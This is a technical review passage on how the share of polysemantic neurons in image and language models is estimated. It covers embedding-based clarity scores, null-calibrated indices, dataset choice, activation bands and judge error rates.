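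A network in which every neuron is polysemantic can still have small circuits. If each concept is spread over five neurons, a task that uses ten concepts would need at most 50 neurons, even if each neuron helps represent 20 unrelated concepts. A network with only monosemantic neurons would have large circuits if thousands of them detected the same thing.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer to that question and picked 23 whose automatic descriptions, taken from Choi and colleagues, were especially meaningful. They chose the 23 by hand, so 23 out of 257 is not an estimate of the share of interpretable neurons.

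One of the 23 neurons has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing its activation alone made the model name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. This neuron has a clear causal role in the task, but the experiment did not test what it does in other text. Another neuron, in a group that helps the model say "Austin", has a description about words ending in "un", which would be hard to connect with the capital of Texas without knowing the neuron's role in the circuit.

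## Scores computed from the similarity of a neuron's top examples

Several recent studies use an embedding model to measure how similar a neuron's top examples are, instead of having human raters or language models put the neuron's theme into words, as in earlier sections. An embedding model turns an image or a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and inputs with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. This makes it easy to score every neuron in a network, but most of these studies report only scores, not the share of neurons that are polysemantic. The closest to a prevalence estimate comes from *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), where a clustering method split 88% of the units in one layer of an image model. The method doesn't test for splits that arise by chance.

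### Clarity and polysemanticity

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that activate a neuron most, usually 30 of them, and crop out the parts that contributed almost nothing to the activation. An embedding model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text, then turns each crop into a vector. The similarity of two vectors v and w is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

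cos(v, w) = v · w / (|v| |w|)

A neuron's clarity is the average similarity over all pairs of its n examples:

clarity = Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

To measure polysemanticity, a standard clustering method sorts the examples into two groups. Dreyer and colleagues add up the vectors in each group and compare the two sums, s₁ and s₂:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

Suppose an embedding model gives every cat image the vector (1, 0), every car image (0, 1) and every dog image (0.8, 0.6). A neuron's top examples are two cats and two cars. Of the six pairs, the pair of cats and the pair of cars each have similarity 1, and the other four have similarity 0, so the clarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The group sums are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles, so the polysemanticity is 1. The table adds two other neurons. The last one needs an embedding model with at least four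 numbers per image, because with only two numbers, at most two vectors can be at right angles to each other.

| Top examples | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Two cats, two cars | 0.33 | 1 |
| Two cats, two dogs | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| Four images at right angles to each other | 0 | 1 |

The neuron for cats and dogs gets a low polysemanticity score because the embedding model places the two animals close together. The score therefore depends on how similar two things are in the embedding, whereas people judged whether they were related in earlier studies. The embedding can miss a relation when the shared property is abstract. Dreyer and colleagues expect low clarity for a neuron whose examples look unrelated at first glance, which would include the ResNet-18 neuron that responds to vertical rails on cradles, buses and fire escapes.

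They also tried defining polysemanticity as the increase in clarity after splitting the examples, but this did worse in their user study.

### Why there are always two groups

A clustering method that must produce two groups will split any set of examples in two, even pure noise. The four images in the table whose embeddings are at right angles have no groups, but they get the same polysemanticity score as the cats and cars. A neuron whose examples share nothing that the embedding model detects therefore looks like a neuron with exactly two meanings.

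A neuron with one clear theme can also get a substantial score. Suppose every pair of its 30 examples has a similarity of 0.6, so that no group stands out. If the clustering method splits them evenly, the similarity of the two sums is 15 × 0.6 / (1 + 14 × 0.6), or 0.96, and the polysemanticity is 0.04. If it separates one image from the other 29, the polysemanticity is 0.23.

Bağcı and colleagues applied both measures to DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Its units had an average clarity of 0.60 and an average polysemanticity of 0.23. We would expect these averages if every unit had a single theme and the clustering always split off one image. The real units probably aren't all like this, and many may well have two meanings, but we can't tell from the averages.

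Bağcı and colleagues also developed a clustering method that does not require a fixed number of groups. For each of the examples that activate a unit most strongly, they record how much every neuron in the previous step contributed. They then group examples with similar contributions, assuming that different concepts activate the unit through different combinations of those neurons. If the clustering returns a single group, they do not split the unit. In one configuration, the method split 673 of a layer's 768 units (88%).

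This counts units with several input routes, but a unit can have several routes without representing several unrelated concepts. For example, the method might split InceptionV1's dog-head neuron because left-facing and right-facing heads reach it along separate pathways. The number of splits also depends on the clustering settings. The 768 units are not neurons in the stricter sense, because each is a weighted sum of 3,072 earlier values, taken before any non-linear function is applied to the sum.

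### Weighting examples by activation

Clarity gives a neuron's thirtieth example as much weight as its first, and ignores every example after that. The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, uses a whole set of images and gives more weight to those that activate the neuron strongly. They rescale each neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If aᵢ is the rescaled activation on image i, the score is:

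monosemanticity = Σ aᵢ aⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) / Σ aᵢ aⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give a score near 0 to any unit that is inactive on most images, however consistent it was. But some sparse units in the paper score 1.00, so the published scores almost certainly come from the version above.

For the neuron whose top examples are two cats and two cars, equal activations give a score of 0.33, the same as its clarity. The score rises to 0.38 if the cars activate the neuron half as strongly as the cats, and to 0.72 if they activate it a tenth as strongly. A weak second meaning therefore lowers the score less than a strong one.

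Pach and colleagues compared how monosemantic sparse autoencoder features and the original units of a CLIP image model are, using DINOv2 as the embedding model. The original units in the last layer had an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Features from an autoencoder of the same width averaged 0.12 or 0.16, depending on the type of autoencoder, and the best feature scored 0.82.

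These scores don't show that every original unit is polysemantic. The original units are positions in the hidden state or in the output of a final linear step, and they have some activation on almost every image. Suppose one of them is a perfect koala detector, with a rescaled activation of 1 on 100 koalas and 0.5 on 49,900 other images. Pairs of koalas then make up less than 0.002% of the total weight, and the score is almost equal to the average similarity of two random images. An autoencoder feature with the same 100 koalas and an activation of exactly 0 elsewhere would score close to 1. The score therefore favors units with zero activation on most images, which autoencoders are designed to produce. The original units' scores vary very little, which suggests that the score hardly depends on what the units detect.

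The choice of embedding model matters even more. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the average score for the same last-layer units rose from 0.0135 to 0.48, because the CLIP model gives fairly similar vectors even to unrelated images. A cut-off of 0.3 would therefore reject every original unit under DINOv2 but accept them all under the CLIP model.

### Whether people agree with the score

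To compare the monosemanticity score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each question, participants saw the 16 top images of one unit beside those of another and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, and the majority answer was used. The units came from the last layer of the CLIP model and from autoencoders trained on the last layers of CLIP and of SigLIP, a similar model.

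| Difference between the two scores | Pairs | People agree with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 63 | 100% |

In the paper's text, agreement rises from 55.7% for near ties to 93.5% for large gaps, but in its detailed results, which use DINOv2 embeddings, it reaches 100%. Agreement over all 1,000 pairs was about 81%. That average depends on the mix of pairs, because the researchers chose similar numbers of pairs at each gap size.

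People clearly see what the score measures when the gap between scores is large. But two original CLIP units always have nearly the same score, so any comparison between them falls in the top row of the table, where 56% is within the margin of error of chance. The study supports using the score to compare sparse features with each other or with ordinary units, but it gives no evidence that the score can pick out the monosemantic units among ordinary ones.

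People also only compared two sets of examples, and didn't have to say whether either neuron had a single meaning. They would choose a neuron that responds to cats and cars over one with no visible theme.

### A test against chance

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tackle the problem of groups that arise by chance. They studied the last two stages of ResNet-50, called layer3 and layer4. For each neuron they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, embedded them with CLIP, and sorted them into between two and five groups, choosing the number that gave the cleanest separation. They then computed three scores:

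- S measures how much closer patches are to their own group than to the nearest other group.
- Q measures how well the groups match the class labels of the images.
- D measures how clearly CLIP can name each group. It is the gap between a group's similarity to its best-matching phrase and to its second-best, averaged over the groups.

Each score gets its own baseline from 20 random versions of the data. For Q, the researchers shuffle the group labels among the patches. For D, they use phrases from an unrelated domain or shuffle the phrases' vectors. For S, they rotate the patch vectors at random. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 20 baseline scores, the calibrated version of S is:

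Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (S − μ) / σ

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, and a score far above chance approaches 1. The polysemanticity index is the product Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂, so a neuron at chance level on all three scores has an index of about 0.125.

Gupta and Kumar do not report what share of neurons the index flags or set a significance level for flagging one. They report that the index separates real neurons from the baseline with an AUROC of 0.987 in layer4 and 0.940 in layer3, so a randomly chosen layer4 neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline about 99% of the time. A neuron can beat the baseline without having two unrelated meanings, so that 99% is not an estimate of the share of neurons that are polysemantic.

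One reason is that the baseline for S does not work as described. Rotating a whole set of vectors together leaves every distance and angle between them unchanged, so the groups remain. Every neuron would then match its own baseline, and Ŝ would be about 0.5. But Gupta and Kumar report that Ŝ alone separates real neurons from the baseline with an AUROC of 1.000 in layer4 and 0.960 in layer3, so their program presumably did something else, such as rotating each vector separately. That would remove any resemblance between the patches, and even a neuron with a single theme could easily beat the baseline.

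The other two scores, Q and D, do not require the groups to be unrelated either. If a dog neuron's patches form a group of poodles and a group of labradors, Q is high because the groups match the class labels. D measures whether each group has a clear name, but not whether the names differ, so two groups that both matched "dog" could score well. The index gives a fairly low score to one neuron that fires consistently on dog faces, but the formula does not guarantee a low score for other faceted neurons.

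Q and D may also explain why layer4 neurons scored much higher than layer3 neurons, a result from which Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. Later layers respond more to whole objects, which match class labels and have names. A layer3 neuron that responded to two unrelated textures could score low because neither texture is a class or has an obvious name.

The rankings are not very stable. Using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated only 0.42 with the original, and changing the text encoder gave D scores that correlated 0.21 with the original scores.

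The researchers also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the patch that activated each one most. A patch from the same group raised the activation, while a patch from the neuron's other group lowered it. This shows that the difference between the groups affects the neuron's activation. It is weaker evidence that the neuron has two meanings, since a neuron with two meanings should respond to patches from either group.

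Estimating prevalence would require a cut-off and many more random versions. With 20, the strongest result a neuron can get is to beat all of them, which would happen by chance about one time in 21. Using that as the cut-off would flag nearly 100 of the 2,048 neurons in layer4 even if none had real groups.

### Several descriptions for each neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* applies a similar idea to language models. For each neuron, the researchers sample 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, embed them, and sort them into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, writes a description of each group from its 20 most activating excerpts. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, so a lower score means a more polysemantic neuron.

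The method gave very different descriptions to one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI's researchers had labelled as possibly monosemantic, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an". The paper's main results don't include a count of neurons with distinct descriptions, and the paper sets no similarity threshold for counting descriptions as distinct. The scores varied widely and showed no consistent trend with depth.

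Five different descriptions of a neuron would be good evidence of polysemanticity only if the neuron responded to more than one of them. To check this, the researchers generated text to fit each description and measured how often that text activated the neuron more than ordinary text did. The score expected by chance is 0.5.

| Descriptions tested | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
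| Best of the five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The researchers emphasise the best score among a neuron's five descriptions, but having five attempts raises that score by chance. When they gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average score of all five is more relevant to polysemanticity, and for Llama it was barely distinguishable from guessing. Many of a neuron's five descriptions may therefore be wrong, in which case low similarity between them is weak evidence of how many meanings the neuron has.

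The grouping method could produce such errors. The embedding model processes a whole excerpt of up to 512 tokens, most of which may be irrelevant to the neuron. A neuron that fires on commas could have top excerpts about cooking, law and football, and the clustering would probably sort them by topic. Gemini receives the excerpts with the activating tokens in brackets, so it might identify the commas, but it might also describe the topics.

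To check the automatic scores, one of the paper's authors described the groups for six neurons or autoencoder features without seeing Gemini's descriptions, and rated how polysemantic each unit seemed. The ratings correlated highly with the scores, but six ratings from one person are too few to set a cut-off.

### Different meanings of the same word

Similarity of meaning can also mislead when a neuron responds to a word regardless of its sense. An embedding model should put the two senses of "bank" far apart, so a neuron that detects the word would seem to respond to two unrelated things. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much of the overlap in neurons' activity comes from shared words. They took 407 English words with at least two senses and compared four kinds of sentence pair: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, different words with the same meaning, and unrelated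 words.

In all nine language models they tested, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. They summarise the difference as a ratio:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same meaning) / (same word and sense − unrelated words)

Each term is the average overlap for that kind of pair. If the four averages, in the order listed above, were 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, R would be (0.4 − 0.25) / (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.5. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the effect of the word itself weakens with depth but does not disappear.

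About 57% of the input pairs behind a polysemantic flag have a word in common. If a study found that 60% of GPT-2's neurons were polysemantic, it would be wrong to remove 57% of them and report 26%, because the 57% refers to pairs of inputs, not neurons. A neuron flagged because of many pairs can lose more than half of them and still have several unrelated triggers. Ait Hou and Hwa also warn that the 57% is not a general measure of how much polysemanticity estimates are inflated.

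Their estimate for neurons is much smaller. Their proposed correction removes at most 10.4% of the flagged neurons, which would lower the 60% in this example to about 54%. The true effect could be larger, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that detect each word most reliably, out of 3,072 in a layer. The correction also requires text labelled with word senses, so researchers cannot yet apply it to figures based on ordinary text.

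## How the inputs shown to the judge change the verdict

A judge sees only a sample of the inputs that activate a neuron, and a different sample can change the verdict. When researchers labelled the same neurons using two image collections, about half received very different labels. In ResNet-18, the share of neurons judged polysemantic rose from 31% to about 85% when judges considered the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. Some of that rise may come from giving each neuron more chances to be judged polysemantic.

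### The interpretability illusion in BERT

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to represent a single, simple concept when it represents something far more complex. The sentences that activate a neuron most may share one clear theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They found the same effect for weighted combinations of neurons, so studying such combinations instead of single neurons does not by itself remove the problem.

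"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two reasons why a neuron can seem to represent a different concept in each dataset. One is the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text, and the other is that common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. As a made-up example of how these could combine, suppose that BERT places similar sentences close together. In a collection of film reviews, the sentences furthest in some direction will probably be near each other, and might all complain about endings. In an encyclopaedia, the furthest sentences in the same direction might all describe rivers. Almost any direction could then have a clear theme in each collection, whether or not the model uses that direction.

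A judge shown only one of these datasets would call the neuron monosemantic, so the illusion biases estimates of the polysemantic share downwards. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any proposed meaning on several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that predict a particular next token, which may behave more consistently than other neurons. It also uses the Pile, a large text collection made up of many smaller ones, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the smaller collections. Two collections can still be alike, however, and the paper accepts that the illusion could occur if a neuron's strongest activations came only from a particular kind of text.

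### What a narrow collection hides

Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on legal terms and on recipe verbs such as "simmer". A rater sees 20 random examples of its strong firings and accepts the neuron as having one meaning if a single theme fits at least 16 of them. The result depends on how many of the strong firings come from recipes:

| Recipes' share of strong firings | Chance that the rater sees no recipes | Chance that the neuron passes |
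|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (a collection of contracts) | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 96% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 50% | Nearly 0% | 1% |

A rater shown examples from the contracts would almost certainly conclude that the neuron responds to legal terms. More examples from the same collection would hardly help, since even a sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of containing no recipes.

The effect on a whole layer can be large. Suppose every neuron has exactly two unrelated triggers, and a collection contains each trigger with probability p, independently of the other. Among the neurons that fire at all, the share that seem to have only one trigger is:

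2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

If the collection contains 90% of all triggers, 18% of these neurons look monosemantic, even though every neuron in the layer is polysemantic. The share rises to 67% if the collection contains half of the triggers and to 95% if it contains a tenth.

A second meaning can also be rare in a broad collection. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) ran 10,000 texts from the web through GPT-2 small. For each neuron, he kept the first 100 texts that reached at least 75% of its known maximum activation, rather than the 100 strongest, to capture more of its behaviour. He then grouped the texts by which parts of the neuron's input had activated it. For one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 examples would miss the second behaviour about two thirds of the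 time, and a sample of 100 about 14% of the time. The ratio is very uncertain, because with a limit of 100 texts the second behaviour can have appeared in only one or two.

### Changing the image collection

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet-18, trained on Places365, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal, both parts of Broden. In the last layer before the classifier, 123 neurons passed the usual cut-off of 0.04 with both collections. Of these, 60 (49%) had very different labels according to the paper's main text, or 69 (56%) according to its appendix. Neuron 239, for example, matched "pool table" in ADE20K and "horse" in Pascal.

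One explanation is that the neurons are polysemantic, but Ramaswamy and colleagues reject it because only seven of the 69 neurons passed the cut-off for both of their labels. However, a neuron can respond to a concept and still miss the cut-off if the concept is rare in one of the image collections. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. If they fill a tenth of each image they appear in, they cover 0.05% of ADE20K's pixels. A mask covering the usual 0.5% of pixels could then include 40% of all the dog pixels and still miss the cut-off, with an IoU of only 0.038. Seven is therefore probably an underestimate of how many neurons respond to both labelled concepts.

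The count of 69 could equally be too high, because two different labels can both be poor descriptions of one pattern that Broden has no label for, such as vertical rails. The share of these 123 neurons that respond to two unrelated labelled concepts could be from about 6% to 56%, and the labels alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to those the network was trained on. To compare two image collections, ADE20K and Pascal, they retrained the network's final layer on each one to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20K is closer to the training data. An estimate based on images similar to the training data describes what neurons do in ordinary use, but may miss triggers that appear only in unfamiliar images.

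A neuron's label can stay the same when the dataset is resampled and still depend on which dataset was used. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) made 100 new datasets by drawing images at random from an existing one, with repeats allowed, and labelled neurons in ResNet-50 with each. Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which matches images to words without hand-made labels. But resampling cannot add anything the original dataset lacks, so a neuron that responds to both legal terms and recipe verbs would receive the same legal label from every resampled set of contracts.

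Yan and colleagues also calculate how uncertain the match between a neuron and a concept is. For recall, here the share of a concept's images on which the neuron fires, the error is at most this large with probability 1 − δ:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of images that contain the concept. If a concept appears in one in 1,000 images, a set of 10,000 images has about ten examples, and the 95% limit on the error is 0.43. A neuron might fire on most images of a rare second concept, but there might be too few examples to establish this.

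*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons in InceptionV3 using images from SUN2012, compared with 19 neurons in earlier work that used ResNet50V2 and ADE20K. The networks were also different, so the higher count can't be attributed to the images. Confirmation required a neuron to activate on at least 80% of new images that fit its label. One confirmed neuron, labeled "snowy mountain", activated on 95% of the images that fit its label but also on 53% of other images, so a confirmed label is not evidence that a neuron has only one meaning.

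### What the strongest activations leave out

Even with a broad collection, top examples leave out a neuron's weaker activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and prediction error changed on 50,000 ImageNet images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Each of the top 100 images mattered seven to eight times as much as an average image, but there were too few of them to make up much of the total.

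This measure probably exaggerates the importance of weak activations. It adds up the size of every change, whether the neuron helped or hurt, so thousands of tiny, arbitrary changes can produce a large total. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) gives other evidence that weak activations matter. Removing activations in a lower range changed an image model's predictions about as much as removing the highest ones.

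A range of activations can be important without having a separate meaning. Oikarinen and Weng describe one neuron that responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths, and most people would call that neuron monosemantic. Another neuron responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A judge who saw only the images that activate it most strongly would miss the animals.

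### From 31% to 85% in ResNet-18

The 31% figure from Mu and Andreas covers only the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to all non-zero activations. They clustered each neuron's activations into five bands and searched for the best three-concept formula for each band. The table gives the average IoU of these formulas in ResNet-18 and the share of bands they call unspecialised.

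| Band | Average IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

Unspecialised bands have formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula in every band of untrained networks, so the search seems to produce such formulas when activations are random. These formulas have the highest IoU because they and the weakest activations both cover large areas. A researcher who applied the 0.04 cut-off to the weakest band would count nearly every neuron as interpretable, even though the labels mean almost nothing.

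La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random neurons and counted a neuron as non-polysemantic only if the concepts in all its activation bands were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this rule. Neuron 368, for example, had formulas involving windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. Neuron 455, by contrast, responded to streets in every band, in more specific settings as its activation rose. The researchers call the evaluation subjective and present the numbers only as an indication.

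The judges cannot have applied the rule to every unspecialised formula. In 93% of neurons, the formula for the weakest band is a list of colours. If such a list always counted as unrelated to the other bands, at most about 7% of neurons could have passed, but about 15% did. The count therefore depends partly on how the judges treated formulas that probably mean nothing.

Looking at five bands also gives a neuron five chances to fail. Suppose each band's formula had an independent 31% chance of seeming to contain unrelated concepts. The share of neurons with at least one such formula would be:

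1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%

This is almost exactly the observed figure, although the real formulas are not independent and the judges also compared bands with each other. The higher count is correct if the apparent failures are real second meanings, but if many of them are errors by the search or the judges, those errors accumulate across a neuron's formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search misses the best formula in 10–40% of cases when concepts overlap. Even at 10%, about 41% of neurons would each have at least one suboptimal formula among its five.

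Some differences between bands may also reflect where activations occur in an image. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that weaker activations often surround the object that produces the strongest ones. A neuron that detects aeroplanes could be labelled "sky" in a lower band because its activation fades at the edge of the aeroplane. A judge might reasonably accept aeroplanes and sky as related, but a neuron that detects lamps could be labelled "wall", "curtain" and "bed" in the same way.

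The two studies also used different judges and formula lengths, so the 54-point gap does not measure the effect of activation range alone. It is still fairly clear that a count based only on the top band tends to be too low, because leaving out weaker activations can hide a second meaning. The size of the undercount is uncertain because a count that includes every band can be too high.

### Activation ranges in language models

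*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports a similar pattern in language models. It compares activations on news articles about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. In Llama-3.2-3B, the most strongly responding units had a separate range of activations for each class, with limited overlap. For one unit, the science and technology articles with typical activations were about computer chips. Those with higher activations also concerned business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those with lower activations included a story about marathon runners.

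A unit can have a different range for each class and still represent a single property that varies in degree. For example, a unit that tracked how commercial a text is might be low for sport, higher for technology and highest for business. The authors also found that changing only one class's range caused up to 25 percentage points less damage to other classes than removing the whole unit, but a unit that represents one graded property could produce that result too.

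*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), however, cites earlier findings that a neuron's categories overlap across activation levels instead of each having its own range. The same findings suggest that examples become more alike as activation rises, which supports the view that top-activating examples make neurons look more monosemantic than they are.

### Where the direction of the bias is unclear

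A broader collection of inputs usually reveals more of a neuron's triggers, but it can also reveal what those triggers have in common. If a neuron responds to all four-legged animals and the collection contains only cats and horses, a judge might call the neuron polysemantic. Adding cows, sheep and dogs would make the common theme obvious and lower the polysemantic count.

The effect on the share of interpretable neurons is harder to predict. A narrow collection of inputs raises that share when it leaves out a neuron's second trigger, but lowers the share when it leaves out a neuron's only trigger, because the top examples are then whichever inputs happened to activate the neuron slightly. In a collection of contracts, a neuron that responds only to recipe verbs might look like noise, while one that responds to both recipes and legal terms would look interpretable.

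## How the judge and the cut-off change the figure

Most of the spread in the published figures comes from how researchers judged the neurons and where they set the cut-off. In one layer of AlexNet, 66% of neurons pass one test and 0.6% pass another. Networks also differ, but they tend to differ less when researchers apply the same method to all of them.

The table lists the main figures from earlier sections. The wording in the last column closely follows each study's own terms, because "interpretable", "detector" and "polysemantic" mean different things.

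| Study | Network | Neurons judged | Judge | Inputs | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet conv5, trained on scenes | 256 | Human raters | 15 top images | Phrase fits most patches | 76% interpretable |
| MIT CSAIL | AlexNet conv5, trained on scenes | 256 | Labelled concepts | Top 0.5% of positions | IoU of 0.04 | 39% detectors |
| Gale and colleagues | AlexNet fc7, trained on objects | 2,239 | Class labels | All correctly classified photographs | Selectivity index above 0.9 | 66% pass |
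| Gale and colleagues | AlexNet fc7, trained on objects | 2,239 | Class labels | Top images | Precision above 0.9 | 0.6% pass |
| Mu and Andreas | ResNet-18 | 128 | The two authors | Top 0.5% of positions | Some concepts unrelated | 31% polysemantic |
| La Rosa and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 128 | The authors | All non-zero activations | Unrelated concepts in any of five bands | About 85% polysemantic |
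| Bağcı and colleagues | DINOv2, one layer | 768 | Clustering method | Top examples | More than one group | 88% split |
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary language models, 1 to 40 layers | 240 | Three authors | About 20 top snippets | One rule fits 80% of strongest firings | About 35% interpretable |
| Elhage and colleagues | SoLU language models, 1 to 40 layers | 240 | Three authors | About 20 top snippets | One rule fits 80% of strongest firings | About 60% interpretable |
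| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | GPT-4 | Five top and five random excerpts | Explanation score of 0.8 | Under 1% well explained |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 50 | The authors | Activating text | None stated | "Typically" several unrelated contexts |
| Ben Chaliah and Dellagi | GPT-2, layer 4 | 768 | Average activations | English and French text | Normalised difference below 0.05 | 1.8% polysemantic |

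Only a few of these rows are comparable. The two fc7 rows describe the same neurons, so the whole difference comes from the statistic. The two conv5 rows come from separate training runs of the same design on the same data, so their totals are comparable. The rows for ordinary and SoLU models are also comparable because they used the same raters and rule. The two ResNet-18 rows differ in judges, formula length and activation range, so the 54-point gap between them has no single cause.

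Comparisons across the other rows mean little. A neuron can fail the interpretability test without being polysemantic, so the 35% figure does not imply that the remaining 65% are polysemantic, and that 65% should not be compared with the 31% for ResNet-18. The rows for DINOv2 and GPT-2 layer 4 may not describe neurons in the stricter sense.

### Holding the network or the method fixed

Changing the judge can change the figure considerably, even for the same network. In conv5, human raters accepted 37 points more than the automatic method did, and in ordinary language models the lenient raters accepted about 20 points more than the strict one.

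In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect when they compared methods for describing neurons in image models. They gave each description to an image generator and measured how often a generated image activated the neuron more than an ordinary photograph did. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect description 1. For 50 random neurons in one layer of ResNet-50, three description methods averaged 0.44, 0.95 and 0.96. Someone who had only the first method would conclude that hardly any of these neurons had a describable meaning. Its score may be low partly because it often produces phrases such as "white areas", which are hard to draw.

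The method that scored best of the three on ResNet-50 had average scores between 0.73 and 0.96 across six networks. Changing the network therefore moved the score by at most 0.23, while changing the method moved it by 0.52. These scores rate descriptions and are not shares of neurons, but a share based on them would also vary more with the method than with the network.

Networks still differ when the method is fixed. The same raters judged the share of interpretable neurons to be 25 percentage points higher in SoLU models than in ordinary ones, and training with a penalty on selectivity cut one network's average selectivity index to a third.

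The difference between two groups of neurons can also be more reliable than the monosemantic share measured for either group. Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, the images that most strongly activated each neuron in vision models and asked whether the neuron responded to a single feature. They varied the number of images per neuron from 2 to 50. The share judged monosemantic fell as the number of images rose, but the gap between neurons that recur across models and other neurons stayed about the same.

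The wording of their question helps explain the fall, because they asked GPT-5.4 for a feature that explains why the neuron fires in "all" of the images. If each image independently had a 95% chance of fitting the feature, a neuron would pass 77% of the time with five images, 36% with 20 and 8% with 50. The actual shares began to level off at around 20 images, so GPT-5.4 probably didn't apply the instruction that literally. Still, a rule that allows no exceptions gets stricter with every added image, unlike one that requires only 80% of the images to fit.

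### How judge errors distort a count

Suppose that every neuron in a population is either monosemantic or polysemantic, and that m is the true monosemantic share. A judge passes a share s of the monosemantic neurons and wrongly passes a share e of the polysemantic ones. The observed share f is then:

f = s × m + e × (1 − m)

Solving for m gives:

m = (f − e) / (s − e)

The table applies this to an observed share of 35%, the figure for ordinary language models.

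| Monosemantic neurons passed (s) | Polysemantic neurons passed (e) | True monosemantic share (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 5% | 55% |

These error rates are illustrative, because the studies seldom measured their own. All three judges would report 35%, but the true share varies by more than a factor of four across the three cases.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction, which dates from 1978, to language models that grade other models' answers. They also show that, in the notation used here, the observed share is too high when m is below e / (1 − s + e) and too low when m is above it. That value is 50% for the first two judges in the table and 11% for the third. A strict judge who rejects many monosemantic neurons will therefore undercount them unless they are rare.

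We may learn almost nothing from a very low count about what fraction of neurons are monosemantic. About 0.6% of neurons in GPT-2 XL reached an explanation score of 0.8. If that cut-off passed no polysemantic neurons and only 1% of monosemantic ones, 60% of the neurons would be monosemantic. There is no particular reason to believe those error rates, but we can't rule them out from the count alone.

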